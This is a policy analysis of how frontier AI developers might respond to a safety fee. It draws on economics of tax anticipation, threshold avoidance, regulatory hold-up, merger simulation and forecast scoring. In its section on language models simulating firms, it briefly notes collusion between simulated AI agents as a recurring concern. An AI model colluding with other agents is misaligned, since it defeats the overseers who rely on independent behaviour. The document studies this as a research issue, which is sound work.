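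A tax changes this choice if its present cost depends on when the owner sells. At 5% interest, a tax of $10 a barrel today costs the owner as much as a tax of $16.29 in ten years. If the government plans to charge $30 in ten years, that tax has a present cost of $18.42, and the owner saves $8.42 a barrel by selling now. If it plans to charge only $12, the owner does better by waiting. A tax per barrel that grows faster than the interest rate therefore leads owners to extract sooner, and one that grows more slowly leads them to extract later. Sinn calls faster extraction under a rising tax the "green paradox" because it shows that good intentions can do harm. He writes that environmentalists often want a carbon tax to rise over time so that the economy can adjust.

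The same comparison applies to the date of an AI release, but the paradox is stronger for oil because a barrel sold today can't be sold again in ten years. A developer that releases a model in December can release another in March, and a high enough fee may still stop the second release. The lasting damage from an early release is that the public faces the model's risks sooner, perhaps after fewer tests.

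The prospect of a policy may affect markets even if the policy never becomes law. *Green Expectations* (Lemoine, 2017) found that coal futures earned unusually high returns when the US Senate's effort to pass a climate bill broke down in April 2010. This suggests that the prospect of a law had been holding coal prices down, apparently by changing the amount of coal that companies stored. The bill would have cut emissions after 2013, but Lemoine estimates that the attempt to pass it may have raised them by over 12 million tons of carbon dioxide before it failed, or about 0.2% of annual US emissions.

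The date that Lemoine studied is a weak point of this evidence. Norman and Schlenker (2024), in *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation*, point out that the Deepwater Horizon oil spill was unfolding that week. They also note that the bill's chance of passing, as measured by bets on a prediction market, fell by ten percentage points over the preceding weekend and then rose by almost five on the day itself.

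Norman and Schlenker instead compared daily changes in the bill's prediction-market odds with daily changes in oil futures prices over about a year and a half. Oil prices fell when the bill became more likely to pass, including on days when scheduled committee negotiations had moved the odds. They estimate that passing the bill would have raised current world oil consumption by 2–4%, and that debating it added one to three days' worth of consumption in total. They inferred these amounts from prices, so the estimates depend on how strongly consumption responds to price.

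A forecaster would need to know when developers began to take a safety fee seriously. That could be long before the vote, and a study that measured only from the day the law passed would miss any earlier response.

### How anticipation distorts an elasticity

Anticipation can also mislead a regulator that tries to learn from earlier taxes. In *Anticipation, Tax Avoidance, and the Price Elasticity of Gasoline Demand*, Coglianese, Davis and colleagues (2016) studied US state gasoline taxes, which have changed more than 150 times since 1989. Purchases rose 1.3% in the month before a tax increase of at least one cent, then fell 3.1% in the month of the increase. Drivers filled their tanks while gasoline was cheaper, and distributors and filling stations also had a reason to stock up.

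Suppose people normally buy 100 units of gasoline a month. Purchases rise to 101.3 in the month before the tax and fall to 98.2 in the month after. This 3.1% fall overstates the tax's effect on demand, because some of the gasoline used in the second month was bought early. If all 1.3 extra units came out of the second month's purchases, the tax itself reduced demand by only about 0.5%.

Earlier work that ignored this effect had put the elasticity at −1.14. When Coglianese and colleagues included the price changes of the month before and the month after, the estimate shrank to −0.37. That estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero, though it is close to what other methods have found.

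The error could be larger for AI releases. If five developers together launch 15 models a year, about three launches would normally fall in any ten-week period. Under the $100 million fee, if existing models are exempt and every developer would rather pay the fee than test, the three launches planned for the first ten weeks of the year would move to December. The regulator would see six launches in the ten weeks before the fee and none in the ten weeks after. It might conclude that the fee had stopped releases, when the fee had only moved three launches earlier and had not made any model safer.

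Coglianese and colleagues could correct for early purchases because they had data on many tax changes in many states, but the first safety fee would be a single event. Even ten weeks without a launch would be weak evidence, because a gap that long would have about a 6% chance of occurring without any fee if launches came at random. The companies' launch plans from before the announcement would be better evidence, if the regulator could get them.

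### Staying below a threshold

A fee that starts at a certain size gives companies just below that size a reason not to grow. The best-known example is French labour law, which requires a firm with 50 workers to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) found that many more French manufacturers had 49 workers than 50. Of the firms with 49, 12% still had 49 a year later, compared with 4% of those with 47.

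Garicano and colleagues estimated from the shape of this distribution that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. In their model, a firm that would otherwise have slightly more than 50 workers stays at 49, and exceeding the threshold becomes worthwhile only at about 59 workers. The firms that held back were more productive than others of their size, so the rule restrained some of the firms most able to expand.

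A leading AI developer with $50 billion in revenue won't shrink to $500 million to escape New York's penalties. A young company might adjust the timing of its sales, though, because New York counts revenue in the preceding calendar year. If it was on course for $505 million, it could postpone $6 million of December sales until January and stay out of the "large" category for another year.

Developers can similarly stay below a threshold based on computing power. If the threshold is 10²⁶ operations, a developer planning a training run of 1.1 × 10²⁶ can cut it by a tenth and lose little performance. One planning a run of 10²⁷ would have to cut it by nine-tenths, which would probably cost far more than any current penalty.

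New York's proposed RAISE Act 2.0 would be harder to avoid at short notice, since it would cover developers that had spent over $1 billion on their models in three years, and a company can't undo past spending. But developers would have more reason to stay below that threshold, because the bill would also require annual outside audits, quarterly reports on research carried out by AI, and a senior officer's certification of the company's filings, according to PYMNTS.

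Garicano and colleagues could detect avoidance because they had data on all French firms. If one AI company reports $499 million in revenue, that could easily be a coincidence.

### Moving before the tax arrives

Relocation also tends to happen early, because a data centre takes years to build and is hard to move afterwards. Faivre and Cen warn that a tax on electricity or water could lead AI companies to look for places with lower taxes, including abroad. Suppose a developer is choosing a site for a data centre that will run for ten years, and sees a 50% chance that one state will charge it $100 million a year from the third year on. At a 15% discount rate, the expected tax has a present value of $170 million, so the company would pay up to that much more to build elsewhere. If it does, the regulator will see no response when the tax begins, because the company will already have chosen another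 site.

A company can't avoid a fee by moving its computers if the fee depends on where its customers are. Irwin and colleagues designed their token tax to be collected where people use a model, regardless of where the company hosts it. A fee for releasing an untested model to the state's residents would also apply wherever the company hosts the model.

### Refusing to prepare

Some safety work has to start long before a fee is due. Suppose the market leader can spend $100 million on automated tests that cut its testing time from three weeks to one. This saves it $60 million per release, or $180 million over the three releases it plans under the fee. If the government drops the fee, the leader saves nothing. It will therefore invest only if it thinks the fee has more than a 56% chance of taking effect.

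The companies' preparations may affect the chance that the fee takes effect. *Markets and regulatory hold-up problems*, by Gersbach and Glazer, considers regulations that work only if firms make irreversible investments that lower the cost of compliance. A firm may refuse to invest to force the regulator to abandon the rule. This differs from the ratchet effect, where a firm holds back to avoid a stricter requirement later.

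An example with invented figures shows why having only a few firms can make this easier. Suppose that each of the five developers must spend $50 million on a laboratory to pass the tests, and that the fee is so high that a developer without a laboratory would withdraw its models. The regulator will impose the fee if one developer is unready, but will drop it if two are, to avoid losing too many services at once.

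If four of the five developers build laboratories, the fifth will too, because otherwise it would lose its models. If none of the others build, the regulator will back down, and a developer that spends $50 million on a laboratory will have wasted it. Everyone building and no one building are therefore both Nash equilibria. Two developers that trust each other can bring about the outcome in which no one builds, whereas in an industry of a thousand firms it might take hundreds. A market leader that serves 40% of users might manage it alone.

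Gersbach and Glazer show that an emissions tax alone may not solve the problem, but tradable permits can. With permits, there is an equilibrium in which all firms invest and the government keeps its rule, even if nobody trades and the permits are cheap. One likely reason is that a firm that has invested can sell permits to one that hasn't, so it gains when others fail to prepare. Permits for dangerous AI models would still face the difficulties described earlier, above all the lack of a common unit of risk.

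A subsidy could also help. *Self-Financing Environmental Mechanisms* (Breitscheidel and Gersbach, 2005) combines taxes and subsidies to overcome hold-up, and finds that under Cournot competition it seems better to announce the subsidy rate than the tax rate. In the example, a guaranteed payment of $60 million for each laboratory would make building the best choice whatever the others did. But if every developer passed its tests, the regulator would collect no fees and would need $300 million from another source.

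### Acting voluntarily to prevent a fee

A threat can also make companies do more. Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli analysed this in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998), where a regulator offers a firm a voluntary agreement and may impose a law if the firm refuses. The firm accepts if the agreement would cost it less than the cost of the law multiplied by the probability that the law is imposed.

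Suppose a law with a 60% chance of passing would require three weeks of testing from the developer that loses $10 million for each week it tests. The developer's expected cost is $18 million, so it would promise up to 1.8 weeks of testing to avoid the law. The public may gain even though this is less testing than the law would require. In the first section's table, 1.8 weeks of testing leaves about $40 million of expected harm, compared with $52 million for a 60% chance of three weeks and a 40% chance of none. This comparison assumes that the developer keeps its promise and that the regulator can get it to offer the full 1.8 weeks.

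*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) provides evidence that companies respond to the threat of regulation. In its theory, campaigning for a law takes resources, so firms can forestall one by improving their conduct enough that consumers no longer find a campaign worthwhile. The paper then examines releases of toxic chemicals in the US, using membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation. Where membership increased, firms cut their releases. Growing membership could also mean that a firm's customers or staff cared more about pollution, so the threat of a law may not explain the whole reduction.

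When several companies face a fee, each would prefer that the others do the work needed to avoid it. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, study an industry that will face an emissions tax if it misses a collective target. They find that some of the firms still have a reason to take part. Suppose a fee would cost each of five AI developers $100 million, and $150 million of safety work would persuade the government to drop it. Two developers can split that work at $75 million each, and each saves $25 million. Neither will drop out, because the other would not spend $150 million alone to avoid a $100 million fee. The other three avoid the fee without doing any of the work. A regulator can't use the model to predict which two developers will do the work, and they may not be the two with the riskiest AI models.

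The threat of a fee can lead to hold-up or to voluntary effort, depending on what companies think would make the government drop the fee. Companies that expect the government to back down if they are unready have a reason to stay unready, while those that expect good behavior to persuade it have a reason to behave well, at least until the threat has passed.

### What AI developers have done so far

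Developers have had time to prepare for the EU's AI Act and for the laws in California, New York and Illinois. They have publicly explained some of what they did, but they may also have had motives they didn't state.

| Conduct | Reason on record | What remains a guess |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI published safety frameworks in 2023, and 16 companies promised to do so in May 2024 | The companies said they wanted to manage severe risks | Whether they also hoped to forestall legislation |
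| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others signed the EU's voluntary code of practice in 2025 | The European Commission offered signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty | Whether signing led to any additional safety work |
| Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only its safety chapter | Meta cited legal uncertainty; xAI objected to the copyright rules | Whether either company expected weak enforcement |
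| Google kept its Bard chatbot out of the EU until July 2023 | Ireland's privacy regulator said Google had given it too little information | Whether the AI Act, then still a draft, played any part |
| Meta withheld Llama models that handle images from the EU in 2024 | Meta called European regulation unpredictable, during a dispute over privacy law | Whether it also wanted to put pressure on regulators |
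| OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024; Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025 | OpenAI preferred federal rules; Anthropic said SB 53 would formalise existing practice | How far either company changed the outcome |

The two European delays were mainly about privacy law that already applied, so they are weak evidence of how companies respond to an AI law that has not yet taken effect.

Release dates show no clear rush to launch models before the AI Act's rules applied to them. OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days too late for the two-year transition period. With k at $2 million, launching five days earlier would have cost about $500,000. OpenAI had signed the code and may have expected to comply anyway, or the model may not have been ready. The Commission also couldn't fine anyone until a year later.

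Competition explains the apparent rush of model releases before California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 better than the law does. Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly declared a "code red" over the threat from Google. In the example, avoiding the law's maximum penalty of $1 million would justify moving a launch by only one week. If a developer could comply by writing a report for $200,000, avoiding that cost would justify moving it by about three days. The New York and Illinois laws start on 1 January 2027 with similar penalties, so a cluster of releases in December 2026 would also be poor evidence that developers were responding to them.

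Threats to leave have been unreliable. In May 2023, Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave. A forecaster who took the first statement literally would have wrongly predicted a withdrawal, though the statement may have been useful to OpenAI in negotiations over the law.

Some of the lobbying was aimed at individual lawmakers. A political fund called Leading the Future started in August 2025 with over $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In November it chose Alex Bores, the New York assembly member who had sponsored the RAISE Act, as its first target. Lawmakers elsewhere may consider such spending when deciding whether to propose a fee.

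Companies have also seen a government postpone its own deadlines. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including the AI developer Mistral, asked the EU to pause parts of the AI Act for two years. In November the Commission proposed delaying the duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. The delay became law in 2026 and moved the start date from August 2026 to December 2027. The Commission said the technical standards companies needed were not ready, which might have forced a delay even if nobody had asked for one. Any company that had prepared for the original date spent its money early. Developers may now give less weight to an announced start date, and a market leader that would invest in automated tests only if it saw at least a 56% chance of a fee may decide to wait.

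## Building a forecast and checking it against outcomes

The regulator can't observe how likely the market leader thinks a fee is, but it can write down what it assumes about each developer, work out what follows, and compare the result with what happens. That takes seven steps:

1. Define the decision and the date. Nobody can check a forecast that developers will "take safety more seriously". Anyone can check whether Developer A releases a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations between 1 January and 30 June without passing the fixed tests.
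2. List the firms and what each could do, including firms that the fee doesn't cover.
3. State each firm's aims and constraints, such as what a week's delay costs it, how much cash and computing power it has, and what it has promised investors.
4. Put a range on every number that nobody knows.
5. Solve for every equilibrium. A forecaster who stops at the first one may never learn that there is another.
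6. Give a probability to each combination of actions.
7. Name in advance the observation that would change the forecast, and say by how much.

### A game with two outcomes

Suppose two developers each have a new model ready. Each can release it at once or hold it back until it passes the tests, and a developer that releases an untested model owes a fee F. The table shows what one developer earns, in billions of dollars.

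| Developer's choice | Rival holds back | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 2 |
| Release | 12 − F | 7 − F |

If its rival holds back, a developer gains by releasing only when the fee is below 2. If its rival releases, it gains by releasing too whenever the fee is below 5. So both release at any fee below 2, although both would earn more by holding back, and both hold back at any fee above 5. Between 2 and 5, each does best by copying the other, and there are two equilibria. (The regulator's $100 million charge is only 0.1 on this scale and would change nothing.)

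When the fee is between 2 and 5, either outcome can persist. Suppose the fee starts at zero and rises slowly, and each developer expects the other to repeat its last choice. Both keep releasing until the fee passes 5. If the regulator then lowers the fee, both keep holding back until it falls below 2.

An elasticity can't describe this response. Suppose both developers are releasing without testing, and neither changes its plans when the fee rises from 2.5 to 4.5. The measured elasticity is then zero. But a further rise to 5.5 cuts the number of untested releases from two to none, and the number stays at none if the fee returns to 4.5. A formula based only on the fee can't give both two and zero at 4.5.

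What a developer does between 2 and 5 depends on what it expects of its rival. It holds back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is above

(5 − F) ÷ 3

which is 83% at a fee of 2.5, 50% at 3.5 and 17% at 4.5. A higher fee in this range can therefore still help, because a developer needs less confidence in its rival. There is also a third equilibrium, in which each developer holds back with exactly this probability, but it makes a poor forecast. If each became slightly more confident in the other, both would hold back, and if each became slightly less confident, both would release.

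### A third developer abroad

If the example also includes a developer in another country that pays no fee, that developer releases regardless of what the other two do. This assumes that a company that holds back still earns 2 if anyone else releases, and that each company earns 5 before any fee if all three release. By releasing, the foreign developer earns 12 instead of 10 if both others hold back, 7 instead of 2 if one does, and 5 instead of 2 if neither does.

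| Fee | Two developers | Two developers and one abroad that pays no fee |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | Both release | All three release |
| 2 to 3 | Both release or both hold back | All three release |
| 3 to 5 | Both release or both hold back | The foreign developer and one of the other two release |
| Above 5 | Both hold back | Only the foreign developer releases |

With a foreign model already on sale, the two domestic developers no longer want to copy each other. At a fee of 4, a domestic developer earns 2 by holding back. Releasing earns it 3 if the other holds back, but only 1 if the other also releases. The game doesn't determine which of them will release, so the forecaster would have to look outside it, for example at which company finishes its model first.

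A fee above 5 still stops both domestic releases, but each of those companies now earns 2 instead of 10, and the public faces an untested model anyway. The regulator could do better by also charging the foreign developer for its sales in the regulator's country, for example 40% of the full fee. At a fee of 6, the two domestic developers hold back whatever the others do. The foreign developer would owe 2.4, so it would earn 9.6 by releasing alone and 10 by holding back, and all three would hold back. A smaller charge is enough to restrain the foreign developer because its rivals have already stopped. The charge would have to be larger if its government would reward it for taking the lead.

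### Estimating the numbers from past behaviour

The payoffs in this game are invented. For real industries with few firms, economists can estimate payoffs with structural models like those of US cement makers and air polluters. Competition authorities use such models to predict how a merger will affect prices, usually in the three steps Nevo sets out in *Merger Simulation Research*.

Economists first estimate demand, meaning how many customers each product loses when its price rises and which products those customers buy instead. Firms charge more when demand is strong, so simply comparing prices with sales would give misleading estimates. Economists need price changes that have another cause, such as a change in the number of rival products on sale.

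They then work out each firm's costs by assuming that it has chosen its most profitable price. For a firm with one product, this implies

(P − c) ÷ P = 1 ÷ |ε|

where c is the marginal cost, and P and |ε| are the product's price and elasticity of demand, as before. If the price is $10 and the elasticity is −2.5, the marginal cost must be $6. If it were lower, the firm would earn more by cutting its price.

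Finally, the economists change who owns the products and solve for the new equilibrium. When a merged firm raises the price of one product, some of the customers who leave buy its other product instead. If a fifth of them do, and each customer is worth $4, the firm loses an average of $3.20 per departing customer instead of $4, so it has reason to charge more. To predict how a fee would affect use, economists would leave ownership unchanged and add the fee to each developer's costs. The equations are otherwise the same, so the record of merger simulations is useful evidence for a regulator planning such a fee.

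A forecast can depend heavily on the formula used for demand. In *Does Merger Simulation Work?*, Björnerstedt and Verboven examined a merger of two painkiller makers in Sweden, using monthly sales from 1995 to 2008. With one formula, the average elasticity for each product was −2.7 and the predicted price rise was 34%. With another, the elasticity was −12.4 and the predicted rise was 13%. They preferred the first partly because it implied profit margins closer to those suggested by the companies' reported costs.

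A regulator would have much less data on frontier AI. Developers have sold access to their models for only a few years, large customers often negotiate private terms, and the products change every few months.

Economists can use a firm's yes-or-no decisions to infer a range for how much it values something. If a developer held back a finished model for three weeks when each week cost it $10 million, it presumably valued the delay at $30 million or more. If it refused to wait a fourth week, it valued that week at less than $10 million. Thousands of such choices can narrow the range to a fairly precise estimate, but a few releases a year leave it wide. The developer may also have waited for some reason other than safety.

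### When the data can't settle a number

A forecaster who knows only a range for each payoff can still work out which conclusions hold throughout those ranges. In the two-developer game, suppose the regulator knows only that a developer would earn between 11 and 13 by releasing alone and between 1 and 3 by holding back while its rival releases. Then both release at any fee below 1, and both hold back at any fee above 6.

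Between those fees, the regulator can put bounds on the probability of holding back. The lower bound is the chance that holding back is the only equilibrium, and the upper bound is the chance that it is an equilibrium at all. Ciliberto and Tamer used this approach in *Market Structure and Multiple Equilibria in Airline Markets* (2009) to study which routes US airlines served, without assuming which equilibrium would occur. If all values in the regulator's two ranges are equally likely, the bounds in the game are as follows.

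| Fee | Lowest chance that both hold back | Highest chance that both hold back |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0% | 25% |
| 2.5 | 0% | 75% |
| 3.5 | 0% | 100% |
| 4.5 | 25% | 100% |
| 5.5 | 75% | 100% |

To get a single forecast, the regulator must judge how likely each outcome is when both are possible. If it gives holding back a 60% chance in those cases, the forecast at a fee of 4.5 is 25% plus 60% of the remaining 75%, or 70%. Of those 70 percentage points, 45 come from the regulator's guess about which equilibrium the developers will reach. The model gives no chance to one developer releasing alone, but a sensible forecaster would reserve a few percentage points for that outcome in case the model is wrong.

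Sensitivity analysis means changing one assumption at a time to see how much the forecast changes. If the 60% becomes 40%, the forecast falls from 70% to 55%. If a developer left behind would earn between 2 and 4 instead of between 1 and 3, the forecast rises to 90%. If a developer releasing alone would earn between 12 and 14 instead of between 11 and 13, the forecast stays the same at this fee. The regulator should therefore spend its time finding out what a developer would earn if its rival left it behind.

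The forecaster should also record what evidence would change the forecast. Suppose a developer planning to hold back has a 20% chance of not booking a testing laboratory by October, and one planning to release has an 80% chance. If one of the developers has no booking by then, the chance that both hold back falls from 70% to 37%. Writing these figures down in the spring makes it harder to explain away a missing booking later.

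### How such forecasts have turned out

In the Swedish case, Björnerstedt and Verboven built their model for the competition authority before the merger, so the outcome could not have influenced the model. GlaxoSmithKline was buying AstraZeneca Tika, its only competitor in paracetamol. The authority cleared the deal in April 2009, largely because it expected pharmacy deregulation to bring in new competitors. Within a month, the merged company raised its prices sharply, and they stayed high for two years.

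The model predicted that the merging firms' average price would rise by 34%, close to the actual rise of 42% (35% relative to rivals' prices). It did worse on each firm separately, overstating the smaller firm's increase and predicting only half of the larger firm's. It also failed to predict how rivals that sold aspirin would react. The journal version by Björnerstedt and Verboven likewise finds that the model underpredicted the response of firms outside the merger.

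US airlines have been harder to predict. Peters (2006), in *Evaluating the Performance of Merger Simulation*, simulated five mergers from the 1980s and found that standard methods did not generally give accurate forecasts. He attributed much of the error to wrong assumptions about how airlines compete. In an earlier version, which covered six mergers, he found that the simulated prices depended heavily on the demand model, as they did in Sweden.

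*Merger Simulation Evaluation in the U.S. Airline Industry* (Linder 2023), a master's thesis, applied the same method to three later mergers. The table compares predictions with outcomes in both industries. The airline figures cover routes that both merging airlines had served, and the actual changes are adjusted for industry-wide price changes.

| Merger | Predicted price change | Actual price change |
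|---|---|---|
| Swedish painkillers: both merging firms | +34% | +42% |
| AstraZeneca Tika (larger firm) | +21% | +43% |
| GlaxoSmithKline (smaller firm) | +60% | +46% |
| Rivals' aspirin products | +1% | +11% |
| Delta and Northwest | +17% | −1% |
| Frontier and Midwest | +21% | −34% |
| United and Continental | +30% | +46% |

The three airline predictions missed by an average of 30 percentage points. A forecast that the mergers would not change prices would have missed by 27. Linder's second demand model did far worse, predicting increases of 61% to 123%.

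Linder finds that most of the error came from changes in costs or in how the airlines competed, which the simulation holds fixed. United and Continental had both been losing money and may have been charging unusually low fares before they merged. A forecast for AI developers could be wrong for the same reason if it treated an unusual year, such as one with a price war, as normal.

A forecast can also go wrong if it leaves out some of the firms' options. Li, Mazur and colleagues (2022), in *Repositioning and market power after airline mergers*, modelled airlines as choosing between nonstop and connecting flights before setting fares. They also accounted for airlines offering nonstop flights where these suit them best, so a rival that hasn't started one probably has a reason, even if the data don't show it. With both changes, the simulations matched what had happened after earlier mergers.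 This is weaker evidence than a forecast made beforehand, because the researchers already knew the outcomes. Developers that don't yet run safety tests probably have hidden reasons too. They are likely to be the ones that would lose most by testing, so the costs of those that do test are a poor guide to how the others would respond to a fee.

Forecasts for sulphur dioxide permits went wrong in both directions. A 1990 US law limited emissions from power plants and let their owners trade permits. Public Utilities Fortnightly quotes a claim that industry first projected a price of about $1,500 per permit, but permits were selling for less than $100 by 1997. The article is sceptical of how politicians used such comparisons, and companies that oppose a law have an incentive to project high prices.

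According to the Cato Institute, the projections for the programme's stricter second phase, which began in 2000, were $500 to $700 a ton. The price reached $500 by the summer of 2004, went above $1,500 in late 2005 and early 2006, and averaged $390 at the 2008 auction. Whether the projections look right depends on the year chosen, so the first step of the procedure is to fix a date.

Several assumptions behind the early forecasts proved wrong. Ellerman, Joskow and colleagues describe a 1990 forecast that emissions without the law would be as much as 25% above their 1985 level by 2005, though other forecasts were lower. Low-sulphur coal also became cheaper, and better technology made it easier for plants to use, so cutting emissions cost less than expected. Permit prices later rose because the government was planning much tighter limits and companies held on to permits they expected to need.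 A forecast for a safety fee should therefore state its assumptions about the cost of testing, which automation could reduce quickly, and about the rules that will follow.

### Asking experts and playing the game out

Where past data are of little use, a regulator can ask people who know the companies. These experts are more useful for estimating the separate parts of a forecast than the final answer. A former head of sales may know what a three-week delay would cost, and a former safety researcher may know how long the tests take. Each expert should give a range before hearing from the others, explain it, and then have a chance to revise it.

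Experts often estimate ranges that are too narrow. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that tests for this by also asking them questions whose answers the organisers already know or soon will. Experts who do well on these questions get more weight. In a forecast about AI developers, the questions could cover past release delays. The method can't fully correct for self-interest, since a developer's employee could answer the test questions honestly and still exaggerate what a fee would cost.

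Forecasting platforms collect probabilities from many people and keep a public record of them. In a tournament that the US intelligence community ran from 2011 to 2015, the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led a team that did well by identifying its best forecasters, grouping them, and combining their answers. Most questions had an answer within a year, a time frame that also suits questions about a developer's next release. Platforms may be less accurate about decisions that a chief executive makes in private, and employees who know the plan may be forbidden to bet on it.

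Comparing forecasts made with and without a safety fee doesn't necessarily show the fee's effect. Suppose forecasters see a 30% chance of an untested release next year if a fee becomes law and a 20% chance if it doesn't. They may think lawmakers will pass a fee only if a dangerous model is close, rather than that the fee would make an untested release more likely. To learn about the fee itself, the regulator would have to ask about two cases that differ only in the fee, and nobody can check both answers.

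In a war game, teams play the companies and react to one another. Kesten Green compared this kind of role-play with other methods in *Forecasting Decisions in Conflict Situations* (2002), using six conflicts whose outcomes he knew but the participants did not. People who only read a description chose the right outcome 28% of the time and game theorists 37%, while groups that acted out the roles reached it 64% of the time. Six conflicts are a small sample, but the advantage makes sense because one person working alone can easily overlook how the other side will react.

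In a game about a safety fee, five teams could each play one company and get a private sheet with its costs and release plans. Several groups should play the game separately, since one forceful player can decide the result. If a team found a response that nobody had listed, such as releasing an AI model through a foreign partner, the regulator could add it to the options in the forecasting model and solve that model again.

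### Letting language models play the firms

Language models can play such games thousands of times at little cost. *LLM Economist* (2025) has them play workers, each with an invented biography and income, who decide how much to work under a given tax schedule. Another model then searches for a better schedule. The aim is to test a tax before a government imposes it. The results can be compared with well-established economic theory about income tax, and there are so many workers that one behaving oddly matters little. With five AI developers facing a new fee, one developer's odd behaviour can matter a lot, and there is no equally established theory to compare the results with.

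*Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) reports an experiment in which models played a few firms in Cournot's game, where the Nash equilibrium is known exactly. The simulated firms departed from the equilibrium, and the smallest produced well above its equilibrium level. The researchers then replaced the largest firm, which had 35% of the market, with a program that always played its best response. The remaining firms moved closer to equilibrium, and closer again when the researchers also replaced the second-largest firm. So a simulated developer's response to a fee may depend on which software plays its rivals.

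These agents also don't acquire lasting new strategies or skills, although they can reason and revise their plans within a simulation, according to *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026), an overview of the field. A real company facing a fee for several years would hire lobbyists, build new tests and find gaps in the law. The same overview lists collusion between agents as a recurring concern. If simulated developers all held back, the regulator would have to work out whether the fee had caused it or the agents would have cooperated without it.

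Simulated runs from one language model share its biases, so a developer that releases its model in 70 of 100 runs does not necessarily have a 70% chance of releasing it. Running another hundred would not remove those biases. A regulator could learn more by using language models from several companies and changing the wording of the instructions, to see which results hold. It could also test the method on real decisions, but only on those made after the language models' training data ends. Otherwise, a language model may correctly predict that Meta would refuse to sign the EU's code of practice only because its training data included news of the refusal.

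For now, such simulations seem most useful for finding responses the regulator has overlooked. They are much cheaper than a war game, so the regulator could run them first and give the most surprising results to human teams.

### Scoring a forecast

In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a way of scoring forecasts that economists and forecasting platforms still use. For a yes-or-no event, the Brier score is

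(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecaster who gives Developer A a 70% chance of testing scores 0.09 if it tests and 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time.

Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes an outcome is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 if they say 70%, and a worse score of 0.30 if they say 100% to sound confident.

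With more than two possible outcomes, the forecaster adds up the squared errors for all of them, for a score between 0 and 2. The first section's forecast for Developer A covers five possible actions. It scores 0.12 if the developer tests and releases on schedule, which the forecast gave a 70% chance, and 1.32 if the developer pays the fee, which it gave a 10% chance.

The regulator should score forecasts of combinations of actions as well as forecasts for individual companies. In the two-developer game at a fee of 3.5, two forecasters might both give each developer a 50% chance of holding back. The first thinks the choices are independent and gives each of the four combinations a 25% chance. The second knows the game has two equilibria, in which both developers hold back or neither does, and gives each a 50% chance. If both hold back, the forecasters get identical scores for each company.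 On the combinations, where a lower score is better, the first scores 0.75 and the second scores 0.5 because she understood the game better.

### Why five developers teach slowly

Over a few events, a good forecaster can score worse than a poor one. Suppose five developers each have a 70% chance of testing and decide independently. One forecaster says 70% for each, and another says 50%. The first forecaster gets the better total score 53% of the time, the two tie 31% of the time, and the second does better 16% of the time.

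The expected gap between them would reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously, after about 84 independent decisions. If the five developers launched 15 models a year, as in an earlier example, that would take more than five years. In practice it would take longer, because the developers' decisions are correlated. If the correlation between any two developers' choices is 0.3, five decisions, one from each developer, are about as informative as 2.3 independent ones.

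A regulator can learn faster by also forecasting things that happen more often, such as how many weeks each test takes, when companies book laboratories, how many safety staff they hire and how customers respond to price changes. These forecasts test parts of the model before anyone has to decide about a release. Accurate forecasts of these things don't prove the model is right about a rare and much larger decision, but repeated failures would be a good reason to distrust it.

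The forecaster should also compare the model with a simple rule, such as expecting each developer to do what it did last time. In the airline mergers, an elaborate simulation did slightly worse than a forecast of no change. If the model does not predict better than the simple rule over several years, its extra detail is not improving the forecast.

Publishing a forecast may also change the outcome. In the two-developer game, if the regulator announces that both developers will hold back, each has more reason to expect the other to do so, which may lead both to hold back. An announcement that both will release could have the opposite effect. To test its model without this influence, a regulator could seal some forecasts until after the event.

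### Changing the fee by a published rule

Since the first rate will probably be wrong, the law can state in advance how the fee will change. Switzerland has done this with its charge on carbon dioxide from heating fuels. The government set emissions targets for particular years and said how far the charge would rise if the country missed them. The charge rose from 12 francs a tonne in 2008 to 120 in 2022.

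An AI regulator could adjust its fee without estimating any developer's costs. For example, a rule could raise the fee by 60% after any year in which a developer releases an untested model, up to a limit of $500 million. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that testing would cost the five developers $20 million, $40 million, $90 million, $150 million and $400 million. If the fee starts at $100 million, three of them test in the first year. The fee then rises to $160 million, and the fourth developer tests too. The third year's increase to $256 million changes nothing, but in the fourth year the fee reaches about $410 million and the last developer tests.

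The weakness is that the last developer releases untested models for three years. If one of those models could cause a catastrophe, learning this way is too dangerous, and the regulator should start with a fee near the upper limit or require the tests. However, a $500 million fee might drive out a company whose model turns out to be harmless.

Starting with a high fee also helps when developers copy one another, because they may keep holding back after the fee falls, as in the two-developer game. But a developer that tests only because testing costs less than the fee will stop once the fee falls below that cost. The regulator should therefore lower the fee in small steps and say beforehand what would make it raise the fee again.

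Developers will plan around the rule, and some may hold back good performance to influence the next revision. If moving a launch costs as much as assumed earlier, a fee increase from $100 million to $160 million on 1 January would also make it worthwhile to bring forward launches planned for the first seven or eight weeks of the year. Charging each model the rate in force when its developer registers the start of training would remove that incentive, though developers might then register training runs early.

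A published rule also needs an exception for emergencies. After an accident, or if a new model proved far more dangerous than earlier ones, a regulator that had to wait for a 60% increase next January would act too slowly. The law could let the regulator suspend a release immediately while leaving the fee formula in place, so developers could still predict what an ordinary release would cost.
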